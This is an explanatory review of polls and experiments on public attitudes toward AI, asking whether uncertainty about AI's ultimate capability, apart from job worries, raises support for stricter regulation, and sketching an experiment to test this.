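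Concern about controlling AI extends beyond the United States. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November 2026, Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Fifty-nine percent called them definitely or probably justified, 31 percent called them exaggerated and 10 percent couldn't say. The share calling them justified rose with age, from 49 percent of those under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60. In AP-NORC's American poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI's development than people aged 60 or older. The two polls used different questions, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between the countries, but it is a reason not to assume that older people everywhere worry most about where AI is going.

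## Does uncertainty about AI's limits itself change attitudes?

Most people in recent polls worry about where AI is going, but the polls don't show whether doubt about its limits adds to the worry. A person can expect AI to become very capable, be unsure how capable it will become, or fear for their job without doing the other two. For example, a truck driver may fear for his job because he is certain that AI will soon drive better than he does, while a retired teacher with no job to lose may have no idea whether AI will stall next year or surpass everyone.

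### What would count as evidence?

Suppose AI could stop improving at today's level, at the level of a good human expert, or far above that. Ann is sure it will stop at expert level. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance it will stop at today's level and a 50% chance it will stop far above expert level. If we number the levels 1, 2 and 3, both forecasts average 2, but only Ben is uncertain.

Ben may well want stricter rules than Ann. Suppose AI does no further harm at level 1, 10 units of harm at level 2 and 100 at level 3. Ann then expects 10 units of harm, and Ben expects 50 on average. Ben's uncertainty matters here only because he considers a very bad outcome possible.

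People may also dislike not knowing the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Red and black can't both have less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, so these people must be avoiding the unknown odds. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. An upper limit on AI that experts can't agree on resembles the second urn, and people might want more caution for the same reason.

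To show that uncertainty matters by itself, researchers would have to compare people who expect the same capability and harm and worry equally about their jobs, but differ in how unsure they are. Ordinary survey questions can't do this. The Swedish questionnaire in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) has separate questions on whether AI will do all types of jobs as well as people and whether it will lead to superintelligent machines that people can't control. This helps to separate jobs from other concerns. But the only answers are "will" and "will not", so a person who is 51 percent sure gives the same answer as one who is 99 percent sure. The second question also combines capability with control, so someone who expects a superintelligence that people can control has to answer "will not".

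Asking for dates has a similar weakness. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that US adults in 2023 gave median estimates of two years until AGI and five years until superintelligence, excluding those who answered "never". A person who answers "five years" might mean four to six years, or anything from one to fifty.

### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested how people react when they hear that machines can outperform them. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video. Some participants saw an interview with an android that closely resembles its engineer, and the others saw one with a small humanoid robot that is obviously a machine. In each group, some heard that the new robots could outperform people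 at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while the rest heard only that the robots could do these things.

Participants then rated two kinds of threat from robots in general, on scales from 1 to 7. *Realistic threat* covers jobs, resources and physical safety. *Identity threat* is the feeling that robots undermine what makes people unique. They also rated their support for robotics research from 1 to 10.

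| Video | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Android, outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Mechanical robot, can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |
| Mechanical robot, outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |

When the robot looked human, hearing that robots outperform people raised both kinds of perceived threat by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. When the robot looked mechanical, the same claim made no significant difference to either threat or to support for research. Yogeeswaran and colleagues had not expected that high capability alone would fail to alarm people. The result for the humanlike robot needs repeating too, because a study with about 80 people per group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.44 standard deviations.

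The two threats are hard to separate. Their correlation was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Support for research had a correlation of −0.45 with realistic threat and −0.30 with identity threat, so people who felt either threat tended to be less supportive. To find out whether identity threat matters among people who feel the same realistic threat, we can calculate a *partial correlation*:

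(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between identity threat and support, r₂ the correlation between realistic threat and support, and r₃ the correlation between the two threats. The result is −0.01, so identity threat had almost no relationship with support once realistic threat was held constant. If we hold identity threat constant instead, the correlation between realistic threat and support is still −0.35. In this study, concerns about jobs, resources and safety explain the opposition better than any feeling that robots threaten human uniqueness. We can't say which of the three concerns mattered most, because the scale combines them.

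In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), one group of Americans saw a video of robots that supposedly acted on their own and could disregard human commands, while another group saw robots that could only follow commands. The first group perceived more realistic threat and more identity threat from robots, and was more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat again often explained more of the opposition than identity threat did.

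Neither experiment isolates the effect of uncertainty. A robot that can ignore commands is less predictable than an obedient one, but it is also more dangerous. In the 2016 experiment, the people who heard no comparison with humans had more reason to be unsure how capable the robots were. When the robot was an android, they were less worried than those who heard that robots outperform people. But they may also have assumed that the robots were less capable, and that alone could explain the difference.

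### Do stories about extinction crowd out other worries?

Alarm about AI's future could make people care less about its present harms if their capacity for worry is limited. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

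The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if the headlines had no effect, so a single result that doesn't recur is weak evidence.

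Worry about catastrophe can therefore grow without replacing worry about present harms. The experiments can't show whether this holds for jobs in particular, because the present harms also include bias and misinformation. The experiments also don't measure uncertainty. Some people who rate a catastrophe as unlikely may be confident that AI will never be capable of causing one, while others may have no idea and choose a low number.

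Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also compare distant and nearby dangers, but ask which ones move people to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They say concern rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, a view they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. This may be good advice for campaigners, but the success of such messages doesn't show how people react to uncertainty, because losing a job is both more familiar and less speculative than extinction.

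### How closely do different fears go together?

Psychologists measure *AI anxiety* with questionnaires that divide it into several fears. A well-known one, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2019, has 21 statements in four groups: replacement of human workers, learning to use AI, harm from misused or malfunctioning AI, and unease about humanlike machines. The group scores are more informative than the total, because someone who mainly fears for their job can have about the same total as someone who mainly fears humanlike robots. None of the groups measures how unsure people are about what AI will be able to do.

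Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, used a different list of worries. In May 2024, they asked 1,330 US adults to rate their concern about eight possible outcomes from 1 to 7. Of these, 1,236 answered the question about sentient robots.

| Possible outcome | Average concern | Extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| False photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 38% |
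| AI calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information | 5.26 | 35% |
| AI threatens your job | 4.56 | 21% |
| Children prefer robots to people | 4.47 | 23% |
| Robots become sentient or conscious | 4.42 | 22% |
| Predictions of crime lead to over-policing | 4.29 | 20% |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 17% |
| Robots care for the elderly | 4.00 | 18% |

Jobs were by far the most common fear that people volunteered in the study by Moreira and colleagues, but they come only third here. Concern about sentient robots was almost as high as concern about jobs, and practically the same share of people were extremely concerned about each. But fear of sentient robots isn't necessarily fear of more capable ones.

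The eight worries tend to occur together. Palm and colleagues combined them into one scale and reported its *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, as 0.87. If r is the average correlation between two questions and k is the number of questions, then

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between answers, so people who worry more than average about one outcome tend to worry more about the others. The common source could be a belief that AI will become very capable or anxiety about technology in general.

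Palm and colleagues also found that, holding other characteristics constant, people who trusted science or had used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned, and women were more concerned than men. The question closest to uncertainty was whether scientists should understand every problem that might arise before they release more AI applications. Each additional point of agreement, again from 1 to 7, went with 0.22 more points of concern, or about 1.3 points between complete disagreement and complete agreement. Support for developing AI further was only about 0.4 points lower across the same range. However, the question measures how cautious people think scientists should be, and someone quite sure that AI will soon stall could still want them to be careful.

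*Intolerance of uncertainty*, a general tendency to be distressed by not knowing what will happen, would be a better measure of how people react to doubt. Neither Palm and colleagues nor the regulation survey below included it. Even if people with this trait were more anxious about AI, that might be because they don't know whether they will keep their jobs. A more convincing test would be whether the trait predicts fear of losing control of AI among people who are equally worried about work.

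### Who wants stricter rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to measuring uncertainty. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

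People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 percent. The preference for safety was stronger among people who had said beforehand that AI's consequences for society were unpredictable. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted this when they registered the study, before they saw the data.

This is suggestive evidence that uncertainty matters, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI's consequences, not its upper limit. Someone may be certain that AI will become superintelligent and still have no idea what would happen then. They also varied the proposals at random, but not how unpredictable AI seemed to people, so those who found it unpredictable may have differed in other ways, including how worried they were about their jobs.

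Job worry could produce such a result by itself. Suppose 80 percent of people who are worried about their jobs prefer safety, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, and that thinking AI unpredictable makes no difference. Suppose also that the people who find AI unpredictable are more often worried about their jobs:

| View of AI's consequences | Worried about jobs | Not worried about jobs | Prefer safety |
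|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who say unpredictable | 80 | 20 | 74 |
| 100 people who say predictable | 20 | 80 | 56 |

The two groups differ by 18 percentage points, although uncertainty has no effect at all in this example.

Other results from the survey suggest that worry about jobs doesn't fully explain the preference for safety. That preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and someone who fears for their job has no obvious personal reason to want safer military AI. Support for regulation in general also didn't differ significantly between occupations, although the survey used only a few broad categories. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether they expected AI in the workplace to affect them positively or negatively, so they could investigate further by comparing people who gave the same answer but disagreed about how predictable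 AI is.

It is even less clear whether people who expect very capable AI are more likely to want a pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to examine support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. It considered perceived risk and trust in governments, AI companies and the technology itself as possible explanations for that support. Perceived risk is a poor substitute for expected capability, since people may think AI is risky because they expect it to become too powerful or because it makes so many mistakes. A proper test would have to measure expected capability and worry about jobs separately, then check whether expected capability still predicts support for a pause among people equally worried about jobs.

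### An experiment that could isolate uncertainty

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski, Hoes and their colleagues all changed what people believed about AI or robots, but none of them changed only how uncertain people were. An experiment could do this by giving everyone a forecast of the share of some fixed set of difficult scientific problems that AI will ever be able to solve. Science is a better subject than office work here because it reminds fewer people of their own jobs. The researchers would assign participants at random to one of four forecasts:

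| Central forecast | Experts largely agree | Experts disagree widely |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% to 35% | 5% to 55% |
| 70% | 65% to 75% | 45% to 95% |

Expected capability would matter if people who read the 70 percent forecasts wanted stricter rules than those who read the 30 percent forecasts. Uncertainty would matter too if people who read the wide ranges wanted stricter rules than those who read the narrow ones. The researchers should also ask participants for their own lowest, most likely and highest estimates, because some people will ignore the forecast. A wide range could also raise a participant's most likely estimate, which would mean the experiment had changed expectations as well as uncertainty.

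A wide range also includes more extreme possibilities, so people might react only to the worst case, as Ben does. Two further groups could help separate this reaction from a dislike of unknown odds. Both would read the same wide range, but one would be told that experts agree on the probability of each outcome, and the other that experts can't agree on any probabilities. If the second group wanted stricter rules but expected the same capability and harm as the first, ambiguity aversion would be a likely explanation.

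The researchers should take similar care with job worry. They could measure it after participants have read the forecast and compare those with equal scores, but the forecast may itself have changed how worried they are. It would be safer to ask a random half of the participants to imagine that the government guarantees the income of anyone who loses a job to AI. If uncertainty affected support for a pause just as much in that half, fear of losing income is very unlikely to be the reason. Some people would still fear losing work they enjoy, so the researchers should ask about that separately.

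Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people who read wide ranges and as many who read narrow ones, or roughly 3,100 across the four main groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing whether a guaranteed income changes the effect would take several times as many people. The researchers should also allow for an effect in either direction. Some people who hear that experts can't agree may want a pause until the experts know more, while others may decide that nobody has shown there is anything to worry about.
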